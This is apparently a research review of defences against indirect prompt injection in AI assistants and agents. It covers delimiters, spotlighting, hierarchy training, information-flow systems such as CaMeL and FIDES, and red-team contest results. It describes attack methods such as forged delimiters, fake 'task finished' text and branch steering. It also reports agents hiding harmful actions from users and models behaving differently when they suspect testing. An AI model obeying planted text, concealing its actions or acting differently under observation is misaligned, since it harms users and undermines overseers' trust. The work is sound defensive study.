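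More examples of injections wouldn't remove this limit, because a false sentence can be worded just like a true one. Suppose the finance department moves the company's account to another bank and announces the new account number in one sentence. An attacker can copy the announcement and replace the number. A detector that reads only the text has no basis for scoring either version higher, and if it flags both, employees lose the correct number too. To distinguish them, the detector would need to know which number the bank has on record or who uploaded each file. A sender's name inside the text wouldn't be enough, because the attacker can forge it, as Choi and colleagues showed.

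## Can labels or training make a model read a passage without obeying it?

Developers can also leave planted text in the context window and try to change how the model treats it. The simplest measures put marks or warnings around outside text. Others change the model's training, or the numbers that represent the text inside the model. All of them target planted instructions, so none would stop the false account number in the travel example.

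### Delimiters and warnings

A delimiter is a mark that shows where outside text begins or ends. The harness puts one on each side of a passage and adds an instruction to treat everything between them as information. This requires no retraining and adds a few tokens. Panthi and colleagues found that delimiters, combined with an instruction, stopped several commercial models from mixing a user's remark into a pasted document.

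An attacker who can predict the mark that closes a passage can include a copy of it in a planted passage, so that the words after the copy appear to be outside the passage. Using a new random code in the mark for each request prevents this forgery, but the model may still act on a sentence that is correctly marked as text from an external source.

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that leaves the label intact. The attacker plants text in a tool result, falsely stating that the user's task is finished and presenting an order as the next request. Across 1,000 conversations with a harmless order to print one word, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on GPT-4o and 99.4% on o3-mini. The lowest rate among 12 models was 60.5%, for Llama 3.1 8B. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and getting a model to print a word is easier than getting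 it to leak a file.

Warnings in the system prompt have mixed effects. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on IHEval, a public test in which a user's message contradicts the system prompt, for example over the format of the answer. A prompt explaining which instructions take priority raised the average score of Qwen3 8B on these conflicts from 26.8% to 38.2%, but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 23.2% to 14.5%. Developers therefore need to test a warning on the model they plan to use.

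### Spotlighting

A delimiter marks only the edges of a passage, and a sentence in the middle of a long document may be thousands of tokens from either edge. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, transforms the outside text so that every part of it looks different from the developer's and user's words. In one version, the harness replaces the spaces with an unusual character. The first passage of the travel example would then begin:

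File^the^claim^in^the^expense^portal^within^30^days

The system prompt explains that words joined in this way come from a document and that the model must not follow instructions among them. The harness applies the transformation after the outsider has written the text, so a planted instruction gets the same marks as everything else. A stronger version encodes the whole passage in another alphabet, which the model has to decode as it reads, so a planted instruction no longer resembles a user's request.

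Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks fixed in advance from more than 50% to less than 2% on the GPT models of the time. The method also has practical drawbacks. Smaller models make mistakes when they decode text, and an assistant that has to quote a contract or edit a program exactly must first undo the marks.

Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking partly from style. Spotlighting changes how the text looks, so it could work by removing some of the style that makes a planted order look like a user's message. But the rule against obeying marked text is itself an instruction in the prompt, and the model may fail to apply it.

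### What developers want their models to do

Training can teach a model to follow such a rule, but the developer first has to decide what the rule is. OpenAI publishes its choice in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under it, tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority by default, wherever they appear in the input, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user or developer can delegate authority to such text, for instance by asking the model to carry out the steps in a file.

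Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes a looser arrangement. Claude generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses that build on its models, then to users, but this is not a strict hierarchy. Users keep some protections that a business cannot remove, and Claude should trust a business less if it gives clearly harmful instructions. Documents, search results and tool outputs are outside this ranking. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when it decides what to do.

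The two documents agree about the supplier's file in the travel example and differ mainly over conflicts between people with real authority. Both describe how a model is meant to behave, but neither measures how often it does so.

### Training on examples of conflict

OpenAI researchers led by Wallace described the basic training method in 2024. They generated conversations in which instructions from different roles conflict and trained the model on the right response to each. For indirect injection, they planted an instruction in a tool's output and trained the model to give the answer it should have given without that instruction. After many such examples, the model becomes less likely to treat text under a tool label as a request.

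StruQ, a method that Chen and colleagues published the same year, combines training with stricter formatting. The harness puts the developer's instruction and the outside data into separate fields, with reserved tokens between them, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks, some with an extra instruction planted in the data field, using target outputs that answered only the instruction in the developer's field.

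StruQ trains the model on the good answer. SecAlign, a successor from an overlapping group of researchers, also trains it away from the bad one. Each example consists of an input $x$ with a planted order, an answer $y^{+}$ that does the user's task, and an answer $y^{-}$ that obeys the order. Training adjusts the model $\pi$ to minimise

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

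Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose, for illustration, that training doubles the probability of the good answer and cuts the probability of the bad one to an eighth of its starting value. The bracket becomes $\log 2+\log 8=\log 16$. With $\beta=1$, the loss falls to $-\log(16/17)$, or about 0.06. Further training on this example would reduce the loss very little, so later updates come mostly from examples that the model still gets wrong.

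Both methods depend on the attacks in the training set, which a developer can update by hand or with another model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by self-play. The Hacker News' *OpenAI's GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that OpenAI rewards the attacker for causing a valid failure and the defending models for resisting it while they complete their original task. If the reward didn't depend on completing the task, a defending model could score well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods.

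GPT-Red found successful indirect injections against GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human testers did. In another trial, it attacked an AI-run vending machine built by Andon Labs and achieved all three of its goals, including canceling another customer's order. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol and reports one-sixth as many failures as with GPT-5.5, its best model four months earlier. That comparison comes from a benchmark of direct injections, so it doesn't establish the same improvement for injections in documents.

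### Giving outside text different embeddings

All this training leaves the model's first step unchanged, in which "send" has the same embedding in an instruction and in a supplier's file. Some researchers change that step. One method, instructional segment embedding (ISE), learns one list of numbers per role and adds it to the embedding of every token with that role:

$$h_i=E_{\text{token}}(x_i)+E_{\text{role}}(s_i),$$

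where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $s_i$ its role. The label then accompanies every word and isn't limited to a marker at the start of a message.

*ASIDE* (ICLR 2026) marks data tokens with a fixed rotation, which adds no learned parameters. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotated pair has the same length as the original but is perpendicular to it, since their inner product is 3·(−1) + 1·3 = 0. The researchers then fine-tune the model on ordinary instruction data so that it learns to read both rotated and unrotated embeddings. They report better separation of instructions and data, and more resistance to injection, even though the training set contained no attacks.

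Ma and colleagues point out that *ASIDE* divides text into only two kinds, text the model may execute and text it may not, whereas a hierarchy has several ranks. The harness also has to identify which tokens are data, and it may get this wrong, as He and colleagues showed with delegated tasks. Later layers still combine the two kinds of text, so giving them different initial representations makes the distinction easier to learn but does not enforce it. This is consistent with Pant and colleagues' claim that no method inside the model can guarantee separation.

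Role embeddings can also wear off. Liu and colleagues compared a Llama model trained with ISE with the unmodified model, in single exchanges and in longer conversations. The scores show how well the model kept to the system prompt's rules:

| Llama 3.1 8B | No conflict, one exchange | Conflict, one exchange | Conflict, several exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66.1% | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| Trained with ISE | 42.1% | 26.8% | 12.6% |
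| Liu and colleagues' repair, without training | 73.5% | 52.1% | 50.7% |

ISE helped in single exchanges and did harm in longer ones. It also cost the model a third of its score when nothing conflicted.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues measured how much each role influences the next word. They ran the model with the full prompt $\mathcal P$ and again without the text of role $R$, then calculated

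$$I(R)=\mathrm{JSD}\big(P(\cdot\mid\mathcal P)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid\mathcal P\setminus R)\big).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two sets of probabilities for the next word are identical, and it grows as they differ more. In longer conversations, the user's text had more influence on average than the system prompt, even when the model obeyed the system prompt. Some of that influence is unavoidable because the user's message contains the task, and removing the task will change the answer.

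The repair compares these influences while the model writes. When a lower role outweighs a higher one, the repair makes the words that the lower role favours less likely. On Qwen3 8B, it scored 41.9% in long conflicts, while a competing method that trains the model to reason about the hierarchy scored 51.7%. All these conflicts are between the system and user roles in small open models, so the results are indirect evidence about planted passages.

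### Where a hierarchy breaks

A model that obeys the wrong instruction may have overlooked the right one, noticed both but ranked them wrongly, or ranked them correctly in its reasoning but still followed the wrong one in its answer. A failed test doesn't show which of these happened. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, June 2026) uses the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer to find the point of failure.

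The researchers took cases from IHEval in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the prompt and the request. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 conflicts over formatting rules and 1,860 over safety, such as keeping an access code secret. Longer conversations generally produced more failures. In the formatting tasks, the two open models increasingly failed because they overlooked the rule in the system prompt. Qwen's safety failures came mostly from ranking the instructions wrongly. Claude's came mostly from the last stage, when a model has to act on its reasoning. In one kind of failure at this stage, a model reasons that it must not reveal a code and then includes the code when it describes its instructions.

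In a smaller experiment, the system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English and the user asked for French. Gemma obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. When the researchers asked it directly whether the two instructions conflicted, it almost always answered correctly, however many exchanges they had inserted. The model could recognise the conflict but did not do so while carrying out the user's task.

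Kariyappa and Suh used this in two repairs that need no training. One runs a second copy of the model alongside the first that only checks the latest message for a conflict. If it finds one, the harness discards the answer in progress, adds a warning and starts again. The other checks the completed draft for violations and has the model rewrite it. On fixed formatting conflicts, checking the draft removed 81% to 99% of the failures, depending on the model.

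The researchers also let an attacking model revise its text up to eight times in response to the target's replies. This adaptive test used 160 cases per model.

| | Check of the input | Check of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in adaptive attack success, Gemma 4 31B | 56% | 49% |
| Reduction in adaptive attack success, GPT-5.3 | 45% | 30% |
| Needless warnings on formatting tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 13.9% |
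| Typical response time on Gemma (46.8 seconds without a check) | 54.8 seconds | 69.4 seconds |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less from either check, and a general reminder to respect the hierarchy made it more vulnerable to the adaptive attacks. Nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded did so even though the input check had flagged them and the model had received a specific warning, so better detection alone would not have helped much.

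Only one of the experiments placed the conflicting text in tool outputs, where a planted passage would be. In AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, both checks reduced the attack success rate on Gemma from 3.69% to zero and left its ordinary performance intact. The other two models' attack success rates started at 0.53% and zero, so the test could hardly show an improvement.

### What adaptive attacks did to published defences

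*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences, including spotlighting, StruQ and SecAlign, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In the original evaluations, the results for spotlighting, StruQ and SecAlign had looked excellent, and most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero.

As in the detector tests, these attackers were far better equipped than most outsiders, so the result doesn't predict everyday losses well. But a near-zero attack success rate against fixed attacks may show only that the test resembles the training set.

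### Thousands of people trying to break the same models

Public competitions provide another kind of adaptive attack, in which participants try to win prize money by revising their text after seeing how a model responds. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Indirect injections aimed at extracting confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time on average, compared with 7.8% for direct ones. When the organisers reran a selected set of the attacks, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours with one query. With ten queries, most models broke their rules in nearly all of the target behaviours.

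A later contest, run by the security company Gray Swan in late 2025, concentrated on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The participants attacked agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a screen, in 37 scored scenarios. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

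Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. These rates are lower because an attempt counts as a success only if the model also conceals the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough to count in about half of those. For many purposes the 16% figure is the relevant one, because a company loses the files an agent deletes whether or not the agent reports the deletion.

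Other conditions helped the attackers. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. On Kimi K2, the only model compared in both modes, reasoning reduced the success rate of saved attacks from 35% to 30%.

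The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the others, 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests that separately trained models share some weaknesses. Training had still clearly made a difference. Gemini 3 Pro, which the organisers added for this test, followed 16% of the rerun attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

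The study also tested Meta's SecAlign-70B, a large model trained with the preference method. It performed far worse than the Claude and GPT models. This comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect, because the companies behind those models have presumably trained against injections for longer and with more examples. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the study, but participants saw the models under random names, which makes favouritism in the attacks unlikely.

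The contest is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists five further rounds between the first quarter and August of 2026. Regular rounds matter because models change quickly, and none of the 13 models in the published results is a current flagship.

Benchmarks without human attackers also find failures. *INFUSE* (2026), an October test of agents across several model families, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised when a language model judged them, and 15.4% when fixed rules were used. The difference of about four percentage points between the two scoring methods is larger than the difference between some of the models in Gray Swan's contest.

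### One chance in a hundred, a hundred times

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts in the contest, but participants made so many attempts that they still broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The formula for a planted page's chances over many searches applies here too. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

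| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% |

An attacker can get a hundred attempts from one planted web page that a hundred people's assistants open, or from one email sent to a hundred employees.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If a model reliably recognises some text, sending it again gains nothing. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured this on a very small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with a harmless order planted in a text to summarise. Attempts with varied texts were almost independent, with an estimated success rate of 86.1% after three attempts and 99.6% after ten. Repeating the same text ten times gave 93.6%. A warning in the prompt lowered the ten-attempt rate for varied texts only from 99.6% to 99.4%. The estimates rest on a few hundred outputs from a model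 far weaker than those in commercial agents, but they illustrate how a warning's small benefit per attempt can vanish over several attempts.

At the opposite extreme, a model might fail in 2% of scenarios however the attacker words the text, and never in the rest. More attempts would then not raise the attacker's success rate. Readers can tell these situations apart only if the developer publishes success rates for several numbers of attempts.

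### Results in the system cards of 2026

Developers report their own tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. The figures look reassuring, but they come from different tests.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a general test by Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, each attempt would have about a 0.13% chance of success, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 13% of the time. If the successful attacks were concentrated in a few scenarios, the rate after 100 attempts would stay closer to 2%.

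In a separate test of 129 web browser scenarios, no attack succeeded when Anthropic's Auto Mode was on. Auto Mode scans incoming text for hidden instructions before the model reads it, and blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without these safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the cheaper Sonnet 5. The zero is therefore a result for the whole product and can't be credited to the model's training alone.

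Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. The agent tests left out the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, so they measure the model itself more directly. In those tests, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Resisting planted text and refusing harmful requests are evidently separate skills. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the small Haiku 5.5 also improved at resisting injected commands.

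OpenAI published its card for two newer models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on October 7. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, which would mean roughly one failure in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect ones. These figures are secondhand, and they can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.0%, which allows 15 attempts at attacks of a different kind. The gap between the direct and indirect scores is more informative because it matches the 2025 contest, in which indirect attacks also worked better.

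OpenAI notes in its account of GPT-Red that its latest models already score near the maximum on the usual robustness tests. A test that every new model passes can't show which one is safer, which is one reason to train stronger attackers.

Tests may also overstate how well the newest models resist injection, because a model that recognises a staged injection may resist it more carefully than a real one. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of such awareness than its predecessor, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a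 commentary on OpenAI's card.

### When the user wants the document obeyed

A model that ignored every instruction in every document would pass all these tests but fail when the user asked it to follow one. Suppose the employee in the travel example tells the assistant to prepare the claim as the agency's file describes. An assistant that has learned never to act on text from the supplier folder will summarise the file's instruction to attach the agency's invoice but will not attach it.

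OpenAI's rule allows for this case because the employee can delegate authority to the file, but training has to teach the exception along with the rule. Kariyappa and Suh give an example in which the two interact. A user asks the assistant to answer new mail, and an outsider's email asks when the company will release its next model. The user's delegation gives the email enough authority to get a reply, but not enough to override the system prompt's ban on sharing project details with outsiders.

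Methods that separate instructions from data early have more trouble when a user asks the model to follow the steps in a document. In *ASIDE*, the harness marks a manual as data before the model has interpreted the user's request. The model can still learn to carry out steps from text marked as data if its training includes tasks that require it, but each such example weakens its tendency to ignore planted instructions. StruQ and SecAlign face the same trade-off, since all their examples with planted instructions train the model to ignore them.

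Ordinary measures of usefulness can miss this loss. Kariyappa and Suh's input check lowered Gemma's score on requests without a conflict only from 98.4% to 97.9%, but the instructions in those requests came from the user, not a document. A more demanding test would give a model the same manual twice, asking it once to summarise the manual and once to follow it, and count a success only if both results were right.

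## Can the system around the model limit the damage?

Neither filters nor training stop every planted instruction, so a developer can plan for the model to obey some of them by limiting what it is able to do. A planted passage can mislead an employee whose assistant can only search documents and write answers. If the assistant can also send mail, the passage can make it send the employee's bank details to a stranger. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

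### Fewer tools and fewer ways out

Least privilege, the oldest remedy, means giving a program only the access its task requires. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) applies this to each step of a task, so an agent has only the tools it needs for that step.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues used AgentDojo's simulated tasks to test a simple way of restricting tools. At the start of each task, a model discarded the tools the task didn't need. This reduced successful injections from 152 to 20. Some attacks need only the tools that remain. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill must keep its payment tool, which an injection could also use. Written rules can restrict tools further. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites results for Progent, a system that uses such rules. Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo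 from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Both tests used attacks fixed in advance.

To steal data, an attacker needs the three conditions present in EchoLeak: outside text containing the attacker's instructions, access to private data, and a channel for sending that data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users to avoid this combination. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The travel assistant could lose its access to personal claims, stop reading the supplier folder, or show its answers on the screen with no way to send anything out.

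Outbound channels are easy to overlook, since even a request to load an image can carry stolen text. Willison says companies usually fixed such flaws in their products by closing the outbound channel. Users can reintroduce the problem by combining tools. A GitHub connector, for example, met all three conditions by letting agents read public bug reports, open private code and publish proposed changes. According to AgentWiki, Meta's security researchers advise that an agent working without supervision should meet at most two of them.

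This advice concerns theft. An agent with no outbound channel can still delete files on an outsider's orders or repeat a false account number.

### One model plans and another reads

Many useful tasks meet all three conditions, such as finding an address in a document and mailing a private form to it. For these, a developer can separate planning from reading. Willison proposed this "dual LLM" pattern in 2023 and describes it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A planner model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A reader model processes the outside text but has no tools. The harness stores the reader's output under a name, such as "email-summary-1", and the planner uses the name without receiving the contents.

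A planted instruction therefore cannot add a step to the plan, but it can still change a value that the plan uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. If an attacker has edited the notes, the model that reads them may return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

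Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this example in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) to introduce CaMeL, which adds checks on the values. As Willison explains, CaMeL's planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The harness runs the program with its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may read it. When a step computes a new value from old ones, the new value keeps their records. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against a policy for that tool. These checks are ordinary code, so no wording in a document can override them.

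### The travel claim in such a system

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a completed claim form to the address in the company's expense instructions. The planner might write this program (the function names are invented):

```
form = get_claim_form()
passages = search_documents("address for travel claims")
address = ask_reader("Find the address for claims", passages)
send_mail(recipient=address, attachment=form)
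```

The search finds a passage from the finance handbook and a planted passage from the supplier folder containing an instruction to mail the form to a stranger. The reader treats the planted passage as true and returns the stranger's address.

| Value | Sources in its record | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `form` | Expense system | The employee, the manager and the finance department |
| `passages` | Finance handbook and supplier folder | All staff |
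| `address` | Finance handbook and supplier folder, through `passages` | All staff |

The policy for `send_mail` requires the recipient's address to come only from sources that outsiders cannot edit. The address depends partly on the supplier folder, so the interpreter refuses to send the form. It could instead ask the employee to decide.

The interpreter would refuse even if the reader had returned the right address, because the supplier's file could have influenced the answer. The developer can reduce such refusals by allowing a list of known addresses or by having the planner search only the finance handbook.

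### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without a defence. Later tests of CaMeL found much higher costs:

| Test of CaMeL with its checks | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026), all of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
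| Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, banking tasks only | None in the completed runs | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

The tests differ in their models, tasks and software, so none of these figures shows how much the design hurts performance in general. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before the tool has produced any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the planner did this reasonably well only when developers had documented the format of every tool's output in advance. Garby and colleagues blame the low score in their test on the policies, which were strict enough to make many tasks impossible. Turning the policies off roughly doubled the number of completed tasks, but some injections then succeeded.

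Garby and colleagues also separated the effect of the plan from that of the checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking set, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never use. Keeping the planner away from outside text generally stops these attacks without any labels. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, so preventing harm depended on the checks. A high overall score can therefore come mostly from the easier cases.

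Even the easier cases aren't completely safe without checks. One task required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planner wrote a program that looked up each instruction in the file and called the matching tool, which let whoever wrote the file choose the actions. Two attacks succeeded this way.

CaMeL's guarantee also covers only the information flows that its interpreter tracks. If a secret determines whether a program runs a step, anyone who sees that the step was skipped learns something about the secret. Garby and colleagues found a gap of this kind in CaMeL. They built their own interpreter, with a computer-checked proof that information cannot leak through it under stated assumptions. The proof makes an exception for data that a plan explicitly declares trustworthy. With that exception available, their agent completed about as many banking tasks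 as CaMeL did without its checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

### Information-flow control in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, the main system in the paper by Costa and colleagues, uses labels more systematically. Its method, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. Each piece of data carries a label for integrity (whether it is trusted) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). When the system derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, it combines their labels:

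$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y .$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ stands for the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, trusted combined with untrusted gives untrusted. For confidentiality, the result is the set of people who may read both inputs:

$$R_z=R_x\cap R_y .$$

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two. This rule cautiously assumes that every input affected the output, because nobody can yet determine precisely which parts of its input a language model used.

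FIDES then applies two policies. The first requires a trusted decision for any action with consequences and, where the policy specifies, trusted arguments. The second lets a tool send data only to people who are allowed to read it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a sending tool run if it satisfies either policy. In the travel example, mailing the form to the stranger would violate both, because the address is untrusted and the stranger isn't allowed to read the form. If the reader had returned the finance department's real address, the second policy would allow the message even though the address would still be labeled untrusted.

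The planner in FIDES, unlike CaMeL's, chooses one step at a time and sees trusted results. The harness hides untrusted results behind variable names. The planner can open a variable, but its whole context then becomes untrusted, which blocks many later actions. It can also ask an isolated reader for an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An attacker may be able to choose that answer but cannot fit a new instruction into it.

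Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o:

| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Messaging tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The task columns show completion rates without attacks. In three of the four settings, hiding untrusted data recovered some of the task completion lost to the checks. FIDES did worse on travel tasks because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With the reasoning model o1, its score on those tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

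The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of future attacks to work from when it decides which fields outsiders can write to, and one wrongly trusted field could let an attack through.

### Successors in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that comparing systems only by completed tasks is unfair to those like FIDES, because ordinary agents often ask the user before every consequential action, whereas a system with labels needs to ask only when an action would break a policy. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the planner the policies so that it can look for a plan that complies. With the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any user approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that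 had to ask about each consequential action.

*SPA* extends the protection to stored results, which keep their labels when the agent uses them for a later request. Its planner writes one complete plan and receives no outside text, even from storage. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but the checks lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. In tests that spanned several requests, the attack success rate was 0.2%, and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from plans in which untrusted data determined an important action, which many legitimate tasks require.

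*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) replaces the separate planner and reader with one agent that writes code in a strictly typed language, whose rules limit where each kind of data may go. The system, TACIT, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked every injection except one, which was a scoring error in the benchmark. The agent had quoted hotel reviews, as its policy allowed, and one review mentioned the attacker's preferred hotel.

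### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

A plan written in advance cannot use information that appears only during the task, as *Twin Agent* (2026) points out. If a user asks an agent to complete the items on a to-do list, the planner can't select the right tools until something has read the list. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks depend on data in this way, but 44% of its banking tasks do. Separation therefore restricts an agent more for some kinds of work than for others.

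Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have this problem at almost every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out alternatives for whatever the agent might find, such as a login page or a cookie notice. Their plans contained about 40 branches on average, versus about four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

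It also enabled a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an attacker can make an advertisement look like one. The reader then reports a cookie notice, and the agent clicks the advertisement. The false observation triggers a step that the planner wrote, so the attacker doesn't need to add one.

Some requests let an outside document determine the action. Both attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent involved a request to pay a bill as a file instructed, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The same attack had already succeeded against CaMeL, whose designers consider it outside what the system is meant to prevent. A system can refuse all such requests or trust the file, but the labels cannot show whether the bill is genuine.

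### False answers inside permitted actions

The policies in FIDES apply to tool calls and treat an answer to the user as harmless. If the employee asks which account to repay, the reader can take a false number from the supplier's file and the assistant can display it without breaking a policy. Planted text can also make the reader return an empty summary, which the plan will deliver as usual.

Requiring trusted arguments would stop an agent from paying into an account named only in the supplier's file. It would also stop the agent from paying a legitimate new supplier whose account number appears only on an invoice. The requirement wouldn't help if someone stole a finance employee's password and changed the account number in the handbook, because the false number would carry a trusted label. A label records where a value came from, which is useful evidence of whether the value is correct,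 but not proof.

### Writing policies and approving exceptions

Someone has to decide which sources to trust, who may read each document and what each tool may do with them, and keep those decisions up to date. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden. *SPA* adds that CaMeL's protection depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. A rule for `send_mail` can refer to a recipient, but "click at this position" has no fixed meaning, since the same click might close a notice or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore left such policies out of their system.

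When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the usual remedy is to ask the user. People who see many of these questions begin to approve them without reading them. As with questions about saving a memory, even an attentive user needs to know where the data came from. "Send the claim form?" looks routine to an employee who has just asked for that. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* warns that even experts may approve a bad plan if an agent presents it confidently.

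PRUDENTIA reduces the number of approval questions by letting the user endorse a document, which the system then treats as trusted. For an email with ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. However, a mistaken endorsement can do more damage than a mistaken approval, because an instruction planted in the email could then trigger several actions. The published tests don't measure this risk, since Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person reviewing a harmful action would always stop it. They suggest showing the labels and origin of the data in each question but leave the design of that display to future work.

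### Google Workspace

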